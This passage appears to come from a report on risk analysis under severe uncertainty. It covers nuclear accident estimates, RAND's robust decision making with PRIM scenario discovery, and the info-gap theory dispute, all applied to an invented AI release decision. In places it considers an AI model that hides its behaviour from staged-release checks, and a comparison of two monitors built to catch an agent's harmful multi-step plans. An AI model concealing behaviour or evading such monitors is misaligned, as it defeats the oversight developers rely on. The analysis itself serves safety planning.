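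The estimated accident rate depends more on whether reactors are getting safer than on how Fukushima is counted. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque fitted four models to the same accidents. One that assumes steady improvement gives a rate for 2011 of about 3 in 100,000 reactor-years, close to a recent industry estimate of 2 in 100,000. Their preferred model, which weights recent accidents more heavily, gives about 200 in 100,000. Rose and Sweeting (2016) found little or no sign of learning, depending on the database. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) points out that engineers change reactors after every major accident, so the next accident happens at a somewhat different kind of plant.

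The accident record can be wrong for years. A letter about a 1981 paper, *Comments on "WASH-1400"*, disputed a claim that the Reactor Safety Study could not have underestimated the risk, but accepted that no light-water reactor had suffered a core melt. Part of the core at Three Mile Island, a light-water reactor, had melted in 1979.

Regulators have to decide whether to make the correction in the risk estimate or in the decision based on it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wants risk assessments to be realistic and officials to add any extra caution when they make the decision. Otherwise, analysts and officials may each add a margin without knowing about the other's. The NRC's approach seems better, provided that someone does add the margin. An official can't tell from the number alone that an estimate described as realistic leaves out tsunamis and therefore needs a margin.

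### Error bars in physics and forecasting

Even careful measurements come with too little allowance for error. In 1986 Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared past measurements of physical constants with later, better values, and found that the later values fell outside the stated error bars more often than they should have. In 1941, for example, the recommended speed of light was 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The accepted value is about 299,792, a difference of four times the stated error.

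Alexander Shlyakhter later found the same problem in forecasts of population and energy use, where it was worse than in physics. He suggested replacing the bell curve with a distribution whose tails shrink exponentially, which changes extreme probabilities far more than moderate ones. Under a bell curve, the chance of the true value being more than two standard errors from the estimate is about 4.6 percent, and the chance of it being more than five away is about 1 in 1.7 million. If the chance instead falls by a factor of e, about 2.7, with each standard error, it is 13.5 percent at two standard errors, about three times as high, and about 1 in 150 at five, almost 12,000 times as high.

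A single multiplier therefore can't correct every estimate. NASA's margins are based on early rockets that often failed at least once in every ten or twenty flights, so the margins are a poor guide to how wrong a claim of one in a million might be. The nuclear manufacturers' estimates suggest that the error can be much larger than those margins allow.

### Do the factors carry over to AI?

Frontier AI development meets several of NASA's conditions for a large margin, including new technology, competition and pressure to release quickly. But Benjamin and colleagues assume that the calculated risk is consistent with experience from similar systems that have long operating records and complete risk assessments. No such systems exist for frontier AI, so a developer's risk estimate would be a guess even after it was multiplied by five.

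Wisakanto and colleagues explain that the usual calculation is hard to reproduce for AI because nobody can split a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as engineers can with a power grid's generators, lines and breakers. They propose three changes to probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). First, assessors would search for hazards by working through a system's capabilities, knowledge and access to the world, instead of starting from the dangers people usually cite. Second, they would trace the steps from each of these aspects of the system to harm in society, reasoning forwards and backwards. Third, they would break complex scenarios into parts, judge them against common scales and record the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate. The results go into a report card with a total for all the risks assessed.

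These changes should make the list longer and mistakes easier to find, which lowers the chance of a flaw, but they don't show how large the remaining error is. To measure that error, assessors need past estimates to compare with results, as NASA had. The closest equivalent in AI is the record of OpenAI's pre-release forecasts, which cover fairly common misbehaviour that does limited damage. There is no reason to expect errors of the same size in forecasts of a catastrophe.

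A margin set as a multiple of the known risk also shrinks after any repair that lowers that risk, even if unlisted failures remain as likely as before. Benjamin and colleagues justify such a margin by noting that repairs often protect against more than the accident that prompted them. After *Columbia*, for instance, NASA began to photograph the Shuttle's surface in orbit, which could reveal damage from small meteoroids as well as foam. They add that this reasoning fails for narrow repairs. Suppose the AI developer lowers the listed risk from 0.02 to 0.01 by training the model to refuse one type of request. With a margin of four times the listed risk, the estimate of u falls from 0.08 to 0.04, although the repair did nothing about unlisted failures. The developer should lower the margin only for measures that work against many kinds of failure, such as containment.

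### When the loss has no limit

Even a reliable limit on the probability of catastrophe may not limit the expected loss. Suppose a catastrophe has a probability of at most 0.001. If it happens, there is a one in two chance that the loss is 1 unit, a one in four chance that it is 4 units, a one in eight chance that it is 16 units, and so on. Each possible loss is half as likely as the one before but four times as large, so it adds twice as much to the expected loss. The expected loss therefore has no limit.

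In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that climate policy faces a problem like this, in a result known as the dismal theorem. People can't lose more than everything they have, but an extra unit of consumption becomes more valuable as they get poorer. In a standard model its value is C^(−η), where C is consumption and η measures aversion to risk. Write C as e^Y, so that Y falls towards minus infinity as consumption falls towards zero. The expected value of a guaranteed extra unit in the future is then

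$$E\left[C^{-\eta}\right]=E\left[e^{-\eta Y}\right]$$

The expected value of e^(−ηY) is finite if Y follows a bell curve with a known spread. If people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, their uncertainty about Y follows Student's t-distribution, which has fatter tails. The probability of a very low Y then shrinks only as a power of its distance from the centre, while e^(−ηY) grows exponentially, so the expected value is infinite. More observations make the tails thinner, but no finite number makes them thin enough to change this. Taken literally, the result implies that people should give up almost everything today to secure a little more consumption in the worst futures.

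William Nordhaus replied that the theorem needs the special assumptions that the tails are fat enough and that the value of extra consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. The expected loss is finite if consumption has a floor or if there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be. Nordhaus also pointed out that the theorem implies societies would spend almost everything they have to remove tiny risks of extinction, such as an asteroid impact, and they don't.

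Nordhaus is right that the infinity comes from the model, but a finite answer can still depend heavily on where the analyst sets the limit, as Weitzman stressed. In the example with a probability of 0.001, stopping after ten steps gives an expected loss of about 0.5 units, and stopping after eleven gives about 1. Each further step doubles the expected loss again. The analyst has to set the limit among extreme losses, where evidence is scarcest.

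The release calculation has so far assigned a loss of 100 to every uncaught failure, which avoids this difficulty. If each unlisted failure instead causes a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 1 + 1,000u for full release and 2.4 + 500u for staged release. Full release is then best only when u is below 0.0028, a tenth of the earlier threshold. About 300 independent deployments without a failure would show with 95 percent confidence that u is below 0.01. That is enough to justify full release if an unlisted failure causes a loss of 100, but not if it causes a loss of 1,000.

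## What does scenario discovery find, and what does it miss?

When nobody can say how likely or how costly unlisted failures are, an analyst can still work out which assumptions would make a policy fail. Researchers at RAND developed a planning procedure for this, called robust decision making (RDM). Its purpose, according to Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, is to use computers to improve decisions without trying to improve predictions. It works as a loop:

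1. Someone proposes a policy, often the plan an organisation already has.
2. Analysts list the assumptions they are unsure about, give each a range, and run a model of the policy under hundreds or thousands of combinations.
3. They decide what result would be unacceptable and mark every run that produces one as a failure.
4. An algorithm looks for a short description of the conditions under which the failures occur. This step is scenario discovery.
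5. The analysts revise the policy to cope with those conditions and run the model again.

People who write scenarios by hand usually start by cutting a long list of uncertain factors down to a few big trends. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes*, point out that this can discard an important combination of factors before anyone has examined it. Analysts using scenario discovery test combinations first and shorten the list afterwards. They can therefore find combinations they didn't expect, but only of factors already on their list.

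### A water plan for the Inland Empire

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency manages water for a fast-growing part of Southern California. Its 2005 plan was to use 75 percent more groundwater and more than six times as much recycled water by 2025. The agency was confident that this would work in the climate of past decades, but it had not considered climate change. RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) describes how researchers tested the plan.

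The researchers simulated the region's water supply up to 2040. They varied the weather, how much water seeps into the ground, the water use of new housing, the effect of climate change on imported water, and the timing and cost of the agency's projects. They based the weather on 21 climate models, whose projections for winter precipitation ranged from a rise of about 10 percent to a fall of up to 20 percent, with a fall more likely. The plan did well if the climate stayed the same or became wetter, so the researchers concentrated on 200 scenarios with falling precipitation. The plan failed in nearly 120 of those scenarios, meaning that water and shortages together cost more than $3.75 billion over 35 years.

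Scenario discovery showed that high costs were likely only when three things happened together: precipitation declined a lot, climate change greatly affected imports, and less water seeped into the local groundwater basin. The researchers then tried eight revised plans. One let the agency add water-saving and stormwater projects whenever its reserves ran low, which cut the number of failures from about 120 to about 30. Another made every improvement immediately and eliminated nearly all the failures.

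The agency expected local water to become cheaper than imported water, so acting early would save money as well as reduce the danger, although it would also use up staff time and political goodwill. By contrast, a developer who delays an AI model usually has to give something up.

The plan failed in 120 of 200 scenarios, but that share depends on which scenarios the researchers included, so it doesn't mean the plan had a 60 percent chance of failing. They deliberately left out wetter futures. If they had added 200 scenarios with steady or rising precipitation, and the plan had succeeded in all of them, the share of failures would have dropped to 30 percent with the same plan and the same California climate.

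### How the algorithm finds the conditions

Most analysts use the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM) for scenario discovery. Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published the method in 1999, and Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert demonstrated this use in 2010. Ott and Hapfelmeier (2017) use PRIM on clinical data to find groups of patients with unusual outcomes.

We can picture each run of the model as a point in a space with one axis for each uncertain assumption. PRIM looks for a box in this space that contains a high concentration of failures. A box is simply a set of limits, such as "precipitation falls by more than this much and imports by more than that much". The algorithm works like this:

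1. Start with a box that contains every run.
2. List the slices that could come off it. For a numerical assumption these are a thin slice at the bottom of its range and another at the top, each holding perhaps 5 or 10 percent of the runs in the box. For a category, a slice is all the runs with one particular value.
3. Remove the slice whose removal leaves the highest share of failures in the box.
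4. Repeat until the box reaches a minimum size, and keep a record of every box along the way.
5. Try adding small slices back, in case the box has become too small.

An analyst then picks one box from the record by weighing three criteria. Coverage is the share of all failures that the box contains, and density is the share of runs in the box that are failures:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{failures in the box}}{\text{all failures}}\qquad \text{density}=\frac{\text{failures in the box}}{\text{all runs in the box}}$$

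A box with low coverage misses many of the failures, while one with low density includes many cases that are not failures. The third criterion is interpretability, or how easily people can understand and use the description. It has no agreed measure, so analysts usually count the conditions that define the box. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) repeats the advice to use no more than three or four boxes, each with two or three conditions.

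The criteria conflict, as Bryant and Lempert's case shows. They studied a proposal for the United States to get 25 percent of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025, and looked for the conditions that would make it too expensive. They had nine uncertain factors, including the cost of making biofuel and the supply of cheap plant material. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a software tutorial, repeats the analysis on 882 runs, of which 89 were failures. The first box contains 45 runs, all failures, so its density is 100 percent. But it leaves out the other 44 failures, and describing it takes six conditions, which is too many for most policymakers to keep in mind.

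### The staged release as a set of runs

In the invented release decision, a staged release has an expected loss of 2.4 + 100u(1 − d), where u is the probability of an unlisted failure and d is the share of such failures that staging catches. Suppose the developer samples u evenly from 0 to 0.2 and d evenly from 0 to 1, and counts the policy as failing when its expected loss is above 10. The policy then fails when u(1 − d) exceeds 0.076, which happens in about 25 percent of runs.

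PRIM begins with all the runs, at a density of 25 percent. If each slice holds a tenth of them, removing the runs with u below 0.02 takes away no failures and raises the density to 28 percent. Removing the runs with d above 0.9 does equally well. Removing the runs with u above 0.18 would take away many failures and lower the density to 21 percent. PRIM therefore trims low values of u and high values of d, and the box shrinks towards the corner where unlisted failures are common and staging rarely catches them. The boxes along the way look roughly like this:

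| Box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100% | 25% |
| u above 0.076 and d below 0.62 | 100% | 66% |
| u above 0.1 and d below 0.5 | 88% | 88% |
| u above 0.124 and d below 0.38 | 57% | 100% |

The third box is a good compromise and easy to explain: a staged release does poorly if unlisted failures happen more than one time in ten and staging catches fewer than half of them.

Suppose the developer revises the policy to include better containment, which would ensure that d is at least 0.5, at an extra cost of 1. If the developer samples d from 0.5 to 1 and adds the cost, only about 7 percent of runs fail. But every run assumes that the containment works as promised, so the runs can't show what would happen if it didn't.

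Suppose the developer had thought from the start that u could not be higher than 0.05. The largest possible loss for the original staged release is then 2.4 + 5 = 7.4, so no run fails and PRIM has no failures to describe. Staged release appears to have no weakness, although neither the policy nor the world has changed. The developer's 18 clean deployments rule out only values above about 0.153, so a limit of 0.05 leaves out two-thirds of the range that the record allows.

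### Are the ranges probabilities in disguise?

A large part of the appeal of RDM is that people can use it without agreeing on probabilities. But choosing a range means treating everything outside it as impossible, and sampling evenly means giving every value inside it equal weight. The share of runs in which staged release fails depends heavily on where the range of u ends:

| Highest value of u in the sample | Runs that fail |
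|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 3% |
| 0.2 | 25% |
| 0.4 | 49% |
| 1 | 73% |

The share of runs that fail also depends on how the developer spaces the samples. If the developer samples u on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 0.2, with as many runs between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.01 and 0.1, the share falls from 25 percent to about 7 percent, even though the upper limit is still 0.2. The share also depends on how large a loss the developer will accept. With the original sampling, 36 percent of runs fail if the limit is 8, and 17 percent fail if it is 12.

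Defenders of the method can reply that the useful result is the description of the box, and that nobody should read the share of failures as a probability. The example supports this, because the choice of spacing hardly changes the description. When the developer samples u by orders of magnitude, the box with u above 0.1 and d below 0.5 still has a coverage and density of about 85 percent.

This reply seems right when the range includes the failures. It doesn't help the developer who stopped at 0.05, because they have no box to argue about. The reply is also easy to forget. RAND's chart for the Inland Empire ranks nine plans by the number of scenarios in which they fail, and a water manager could easily read it as a ranking by probability.

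Analysts also make a less visible judgement when they decide how assumptions vary together. The example samples u and d independently, but the same cause might affect both. A model that is good at hiding its behaviour would probably have more unlisted failures, and staging would catch fewer of them. This choice changes how often staged release fails, even when the ranges of u and d stay the same. If d falls steadily from 1 to 0 as u rises from 0 to 0.2, staged release fails in 38 percent of runs. If the worst systems are also the most obvious, so that d rises from 0 to 1 as u rises, it never fails.

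### Same runs, different boxes

The results also depend on the algorithm. Usually nobody knows the true shape of the region in which a policy fails, so ter Horst and colleagues drew shapes themselves, blurred the edges and scattered 10,000 points over each. They compared PRIM with classification and regression trees (CART), which repeatedly split the data in two.

| Shape | Algorithm | Boxes | Coverage | Density |
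|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted rectangle | PRIM | 1 | 79% | 80% |
| Tilted rectangle | CART | 3 | 70% | 86% |
| Barbell | PRIM | 2 | 68% | 93% |
| Barbell | CART | 4 | 77% | 90% |

Neither algorithm can match a tilted shape exactly, because the sides of their boxes always run parallel to the axes. With the barbell, PRIM found the two round ends but left out the bar between them, because no box there was both large enough and dense enough. If the points had represented futures, a planner would have seen two separate dangers and might have thought the region between them was safe.

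The researchers also tried an algorithm that can draw slanted boundaries. It did little or no better on coverage and density, and its rules combined several assumptions in one inequality, which made them hard to explain. They conclude that PRIM is still the best choice, mainly because its boxes are simple and the analyst can see the trade-offs in each one. That reasoning is fair when stakeholders take part in the planning, but a safety engineer who cares more about not missing a failure than about a tidy description might prefer four awkward boxes with higher coverage.

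Scenario discovery can also cut too much when an assumption is a category, because removing one category can discard a third of the runs, while a numerical slice discards only a few percent. The simplest scoring rule rates a cut only by the share of remaining runs that are failures, so it tends to favour the larger cuts. In an example from Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen with 110 runs and 30 cases of interest, this rule removes a whole category, including five of the cases. A better rule divides the improvement by the number of runs removed, and it removes a small slice instead. Models of AI policy would probably have many yes-or-no assumptions, such as whether someone has stolen a model, so the choice of scoring rule could change their results.

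Rare failures are even harder to find. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three assumptions are each in the worst tenth of their range, which is one combination in a thousand. If analysts make 882 runs at random, there is a 41 percent chance that none of them produces the catastrophe. With 10,000 runs, they should expect about ten that do. But if they require every box to hold at least 5 percent of the runs, as ter Horst and colleagues did with PRIM, the best possible box would contain 500 runs, and only about 2 percent of those would be catastrophes. PRIM was built to find large groups of failures, and the group may be very small when an AI catastrophe requires several safeguards to fail at once.

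### What is not in the model

Running the model more times can't reveal a mechanism that nobody has put in it. In a simulation of a region's water supply, for example, an earthquake that breaks an aqueduct can cause a shortage only if someone has programmed earthquakes. Because every run uses the same equations, a policy that has survived 10,000 simulated futures can be less thoroughly tested than it sounds.

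The gaps can also become harder to see over time. Popper (2022), in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, observes that modellers openly make simplifying assumptions at the start to keep the computation manageable, but that even people who understand the model gradually stop noticing these assumptions. Those people may then miss the moment when events depart from the model. Popper is criticising models built for prediction and favours RDM as an alternative, but models used to explore many futures also contain simplifying assumptions.

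Organisations have their own reasons not to reopen the list. Popper describes how the US military services negotiate a set of planning scenarios. The process is slow and expensive, and every service has programmes that a new scenario might make look bad. Once the services agree on a set, nobody wants to change it, and they stop discussing uncertainties that it leaves out. The same could happen with the ranges in an RDM study, especially if a company and its regulator had spent months agreeing on them.

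Supporters answer that RDM is iterative, so people can add a missing factor in the next round, and that a failed run often prompts someone to ask what else could go wrong. They are right, and this is an advantage over a risk assessment that a company writes once and files. But a person still has to think of the new factor, and the fault-tree experiments described above give little reason to expect that people looking at a detailed model will notice what it leaves out.

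### Can analysts widen the search?

The simplest remedy is to use wider ranges. A developer who would stop at 0.05 could sample u up to 0.2, or all the way to 1, and use the box to see where the policy starts to fail. The extra runs take little compute. Almost every policy fails somewhere in a very wide range, so the analyst still has to judge which failures to take seriously. But the analyst makes this judgement openly, after seeing the results, so other people can challenge it.

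Analysts can also use several models with different structures. Letting u and d vary together in the release decision is a small example, since it changes the answer without changing the range of either. A larger study might use one model in which AI systems fail independently and another in which a single hidden flaw makes them all fail on the same day. A policy that does well in both models is more trustworthy than one that does well in only one. However, models written by the same team may still leave out the same things.

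For rare failures, an algorithm that searches for bad results and concentrates its runs where it finds them works better than even sampling. Ter Horst and colleagues mention a 2020 study by van Droffelaar that tested a method of this kind, which finds and describes failures at the same time. In the release decision, such a search would soon arrive at a u of 0.2 and a d of 0, where the loss is 22.4. If the developer allowed it to leave the original range of 0 to 0.05, it would also find the lowest value of u at which a staged release can fail, which is 0.076 when staging catches nothing. Debating whether u could be as high as 0.076 is more useful than debating where the range should end.

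None of these remedies adds an unlisted failure to the model. At best, an analyst can add a stand-in variable that represents the effect of such failures without describing them. In the release decision, u already does this. Other models could include a variable for an unexplained loss of several safeguards at once, or for damage far greater than in the worst listed case. Stand-ins are useful because omitting them gives unlisted failures a probability of zero.

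A stand-in works only for surprises that would affect the outcome in the way the model assumes. In the release decision, every unlisted failure causes a loss of 100, and staging never makes things worse because d can't be less than 0. But a longer period of limited access might give thieves more time to steal the AI model before its defences are complete. No value of u or d in the sample represents that. The developer could allow d to be negative, but only after someone had thought of the possibility. A stand-in also doesn't show what to build or watch for. The AI developer learns only that a high u is bad, whereas the Inland Empire's managers learned to worry about rain, imports and seepage.

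### Has anyone tried this on AI?

Nobody appears to have published a study applying scenario discovery to AI governance. People in the field have written scenarios by hand, run strategy games and collected many forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. This work covers a handful of futures, or attaches probabilities to them, but doesn't search thousands of combinations of assumptions for those that would make a particular policy fail. Technical limits don't explain the gap, since the software is free and planners have used it for much larger problems than the Inland Empire, including the Colorado River.

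Building the model is the harder part. In a water simulation, the water that flows in has to flow out, evaporate or stay in storage, and engineers can compare the results with decades of measurements. Nobody has comparable equations for how a law or a safety test changes the chance of an AI catastrophe. A model of international AI policy could vary whether China blockades Taiwan, whether the island's chip factories survive and how many chips the United States has stockpiled. But the effect of each on the final risk would be mostly guesswork, and PRIM's results, however precise, would rest on those guesses. Sharing such a model would also be risky, because think tanks that based their plans on it would all have the same blind spots, whereas groups that plan separately at least make different mistakes.

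Even a rough model could help researchers find out which assumptions matter. If a policy fails only when two particular assumptions are wrong, researchers know what to study, and officials can choose signposts, meaning observations that will trigger a change of policy. The model would be less useful for judging how safe the policy is.

A model of a single release would be easier to build and probably more reliable. Lempert lists assumption-based planning among the ingredients of RDM, and a developer could start by turning every fixed assumption in its own safety argument into a variable. A model with a yes-or-no variable for each of Anthropic's bioweapon filters would have included runs with a filter off from the first batch, and shown how much of the safety argument depended on that filter. A variable for internet access would have done the same for the security tests that led to the break-ins.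 Scenario discovery is much better suited to finding mistaken assumptions like these than failures nobody has imagined.

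## What does info-gap analysis measure, and does it handle severe uncertainty?

Info-gap analysis measures how wrong a best guess, called the nominal estimate, can be before the result becomes unacceptable. Unlike scenario discovery, it doesn't need an upper limit for each uncertain quantity. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed the method for decisions in which people know neither the probabilities nor the worst case. An "info-gap" is the difference between what they know and what they would need to know to decide responsibly.

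### Working outwards from a best guess

In *Info-Gap Decision Theory (IG)*, Ben-Haim (2019) builds the analysis from three parts: a model that predicts the result of each policy, a requirement that the result must meet, and a family of nested sets that represents possible errors. The smallest set contains only the nominal estimate. As the horizon of uncertainty h grows, the sets expand to include values further from the estimate. The family has no largest set, because the analyst doesn't claim to know the largest possible error.

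In the invented release decision, the uncertain quantity is u, the probability of an unlisted failure. With ũ for its nominal estimate, the set at horizon h is

$$U(h)=\{u:\ 0\le u\le 1,\ |u-\tilde u|\le h\}$$

The robustness of a policy q is the largest horizon at which its loss L stays within a limit L_c for every value in the set:

$$\hat h(q,L_c)=\max\Big\{h\ge 0:\ \max_{u\in U(h)}L(q,u)\le L_c\Big\}$$

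Suppose the nominal estimate of u is 0.01 and the developer will accept an expected loss of up to 8. Staged release has a loss of 2.4 + 50u, which reaches 8 when u is 0.112. The estimate can therefore be too low by up to 0.102, which is the robustness of staged release. Full release has a loss of 1 + 100u, which reaches 8 when u is 0.07, so its robustness is 0.06. Holding back has a loss of at least 8.2, which is always above the limit. Staged release is therefore the most robust choice.

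Robustness always falls as the limit on loss gets stricter, and it reaches zero when the limit equals the predicted loss. For example, full release has a predicted loss of 2, so a developer who promises a loss of no more than 2 will break the promise if u is even slightly above 0.01. Ben-Haim concludes that it is irresponsible to rank policies by their predicted results. This goes a little too far. Zero robustness is a reason not to rely on the predicted figure, but every policy's prediction has zero robustness, so that alone can't count against choosing the policy with the best prediction.

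The method also has a measure for good surprises, called opportuneness. It is the smallest horizon at which a policy could do as well as some hoped-for loss L_w:

$$\hat\beta(q,L_w)=\min\Big\{h\ge 0:\ \min_{u\in U(h)}L(q,u)\le L_w\Big\}$$

A smaller value of opportuneness is better. Full release would reach a loss of 1.5 if u were 0.005 instead of 0.01, so its opportuneness is 0.005. Staged release can't reach 1.5 at all. Ben-Haim suggests using opportuneness to break ties between equally robust options. Opportuneness matters little for catastrophic risk, where the best possible surprise is that nothing goes wrong. In this example, that would reduce the loss from full release by only 1 unit.

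### When a stricter limit favours a riskier policy

The most robust policy depends on the limit:

| Loss limit | Full release | Staged release | Holding back | Most robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.002 | Never qualifies | Full release |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.042 | Never qualifies | Staged release |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.102 | Never qualifies | Staged release |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.142 | 0.17 | Holding back |

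The ranking of policies switches at loss limits of about 3.8 and 9.65. At each limit, two policies have the same loss, with u at 0.028 and 0.145 respectively.

Ben-Haim calls such a switch a preference reversal and illustrates it with two designs for an electrical device that has to move a certain distance. Engineers expect the new design to move 6 units and the old one 3, but they are less sure about the new one. If the device has to move less than 2.4 units, the old design is more robust and therefore the better choice. If it has to move further, the new design is the better choice despite the greater uncertainty, because it is more robust at those distances.

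The same effect could surprise a regulator who sets the limit for AI releases. Tightening the limit from 10 to 3 changes the recommendation from holding back to full release. The limit applies to the total loss, which includes 2 for the delay in a staged release and 8 for the benefits lost by holding back. A limit of 3 therefore rules out holding back and leaves a staged release only 1 for all other losses. A company that wanted to release its model could therefore argue for a strict limit and sound responsible.

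If the regulator counted only the harm from failures, the losses would be 1 + 100u for full release, 0.4 + 50u for staged release and 0.2 + 10u for holding back. Holding back would then be the most robust policy at every limit that any policy can meet, so the reversals would disappear. Neither way of counting is neutral, so the regulator should choose one, and set the limit, before anyone calculates which policy is most robust. Publishing the results for a range of limits would also show how much they depend on the limit chosen.

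Robustness does not measure how good an acceptable result is. With a limit of 10, holding back ranks above staged release even though its loss at the nominal estimate is 8.3, compared with 2.9 for staged release. The extra loss of 5.4 protects the developer only if u is between 0.152 and 0.18. The 18 clean deployments already rule out values above about 0.153 with 95 percent confidence, so the protection does not seem worth the extra loss. That judgment depends on the deployment evidence, which the info-gap calculation leaves out.

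### Is it a new kind of analysis?

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has argued against info-gap analysis for many years. One of his objections is that it is a new name for an old method, now known as maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in the 1940s for making decisions without probabilities. Under maximin, the decision-maker chooses the option whose worst possible result is best.

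Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, illustrates the maximin rule with four sealed envelopes, of which you may open one. The first contains between 10 and 786 dollars. The second contains one of six amounts, from 2 dollars to 500 million dollars. The third contains 201 or 202 dollars, and the fourth 200. The rule selects the third envelope because it guarantees at least 201 dollars, the highest minimum of the four, though most people would probably take the second.

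To show that info-gap analysis is a case of maximin, Sniedovich lets the analyst choose a horizon as well as a policy. An imaginary opponent, "Nature", then picks the worst value of u within that horizon. The analyst scores h if the policy still meets the requirement and nothing if it doesn't. Choosing the policy and horizon with the best worst-case score gives

$$\max_{q,\;h\ge 0}\ \ \min_{u\in U(h)}\ h\cdot\mathbf 1\,[\,L(q,u)\le L_c\,]$$

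where the last factor is 1 if the requirement holds and 0 otherwise. With a limit of 8, an analyst who picks staged release and a horizon of 0.102 scores 0.102. At a horizon of 0.11, Nature can set u to 0.12, which makes the loss 8.4 and the score zero. The best score is therefore the same as the highest robustness in the info-gap calculation.

The proof is correct, and it refutes Ben-Haim's earlier claim that his theory is "radically different from all current theories" of decision under uncertainty. *Risk Analysis 101* (2012) adds that the robustness measure was already about 40 years old when info-gap theory appeared. Mathematicians knew it as the radius of stability, the distance a system can move from a given state before it becomes unstable.

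Info-gap analysis can still be useful, even if the method is old. Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, points out that it starts from a different judgement than ordinary worst-case (maximin) analysis. For the release decision, an ordinary maximin analyst has to name the highest possible u. If it is 0.05, staged release has the best worst case, a loss of 4.9. If it is 0.2, holding back has the best worst case, a loss of 10.2. An info-gap analyst instead has to name the highest acceptable loss, which some organisations will find easier, particularly if a regulator has already set it.

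### Robust near the estimate, poor elsewhere

Sniedovich's other, more serious objection is that info-gap analysis starts from a single estimate and examines only values near it, up to the point where the best policy fails. Under severe uncertainty the estimate is likely to be badly wrong, so the analysis may examine the wrong values. He says this flaw does not lie in the use of maximin.

Suppose a company has to choose between two monitors for an AI agent. A harmful plan could take 1 to 100 steps, and the company's best guess is 20. Monitor A looks for plans of about that length and works if the plan takes between 10 and 30 steps. Monitor B looks for slow patterns and works if the plan takes 15 steps or more.

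Monitor A still works if the best guess is wrong by up to 10 steps in either direction, so its robustness is 10. Monitor B's robustness is only 5, so info-gap analysis favours monitor A. But monitor A works for only 21 of the 100 possible lengths, while monitor B works for 86. If the best guess had been 60, monitor A would have failed even if that guess were correct, and monitor B would have had a robustness of 45.

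Sniedovich proves that enlarging the total range doesn't change the robustness values, provided that the range already extends a little beyond the most robust policy's safe region. If harmful plans could take up to 1,000 steps, the two monitors would still have robustness values of 10 and 5, although monitor A would now work for only about 2 percent of the possible lengths. He concludes that info-gap analysis ignores severe uncertainty. Searching around an estimate is justified only if the estimate is good enough, in which case the uncertainty isn't severe.

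The estimate can also determine the decision. In one of Sniedovich's examples, an investor divides money between two assets and needs a return of at least 10. If the estimated returns are 16 and 14, the info-gap solution is to put 60 percent of the money into the first asset. That share falls to 40 percent if the estimates are 14 and 16, and rises to 100 percent if they are 20 and 10. An investor who regards these estimates as wild guesses has no reason to prefer one of these portfolios to another.

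The objection has much less force in the release decision. The loss from every policy rises steadily with u, so a policy's robustness is the value of u at which its loss reaches the limit, minus the nominal estimate of 0.01. Raising that estimate to 0.02 or 0.05 would lower every policy's robustness by the same amount, leaving the ranking unchanged as long as the policies still meet the limit at the new estimate. A bad estimate of u can therefore mislead the developer about how robust the top-ranked policy is, but not about which policy is most robust.

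### Ben-Haim's answers

Sniedovich (2012), in *Fooled by Local Robustness*, called it incautious to use the radius of stability as a measure of robustness against severe uncertainty. Ben-Haim replied in the same journal that the criticism "misses the point". He argued that every theory of robustness starts from the analyst's models, and that under severe uncertainty nobody knows the largest possible error. On his account, the analyst can be confident in a decision even if the true value is far from the estimate when robustness is large, but only if it is near the estimate when robustness is small.

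The analyst still has to judge whether a given robustness is large. With a limit of 8, staged release has a robustness of 0.102, about ten times the nominal estimate. But it tolerates values of u only up to 0.112, and the clean record is consistent with values up to 0.153. This comparison with the record is more informative than the ratio to the nominal estimate, but it isn't part of the method, so the developer has to add it.

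Ben-Haim also argues that the more robust policy is often the one more likely to succeed, even when nobody knows the probabilities. This is true of the release decision. With a limit of 8, full release succeeds if u is at most 0.07 and staged release succeeds if u is at most 0.112, so staged release is at least as likely to succeed whatever the probabilities are. The same argument doesn't work for the monitors, because only monitor A works for plans of 10 to 14 steps and only monitor B works for plans of more than 30. Which monitor is more likely to succeed depends on how probable those lengths are.

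If one policy works in every case where another does, and in some others too, its greater robustness is a sound reason to prefer it. If each works in some cases where the other fails, comparing them requires more information than info-gap analysis provides.

Ben-Haim cites evidence that foraging animals and investors choose robust options in settings where those who bet poorly lose out to competitors. But they make these bets many times, so the evidence has little bearing on a catastrophe that can happen only once.

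The ecologist Mark Burgman offered a more modest defence. He argued that a manager eventually has to commit to one plan, such as buying land for a reserve, and then wants to know how far conditions can depart from the plan's assumptions before it fails. Sniedovich answered in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2008) that published applications, including some that Burgman co-wrote, promise far more. They present the method as a way to find robust decisions under severe uncertainty. Burgman's use of the method is easy to defend, but it checks a plan that someone has already chosen for other reasons.

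The argument continues, with Sniedovich (2022) raising the same two objections in a review of Ben-Haim's 2019 chapter. Other researchers have tested info-gap analysis alongside robust decision making, a comparison this report discusses later.

### What ecologists found

Ecologists have often used info-gap analysis, and Keith Hayes and three colleagues reviewed these applications in *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory* (2013). They advise ecologists against using the method by default under severe uncertainty. Sniedovich had already raised two of their concerns, that the results are sensitive to the initial estimate and that the analysis is local. They add that analysts choose the scale for measuring errors arbitrarily and introduce ideas of plausibility during the analysis.

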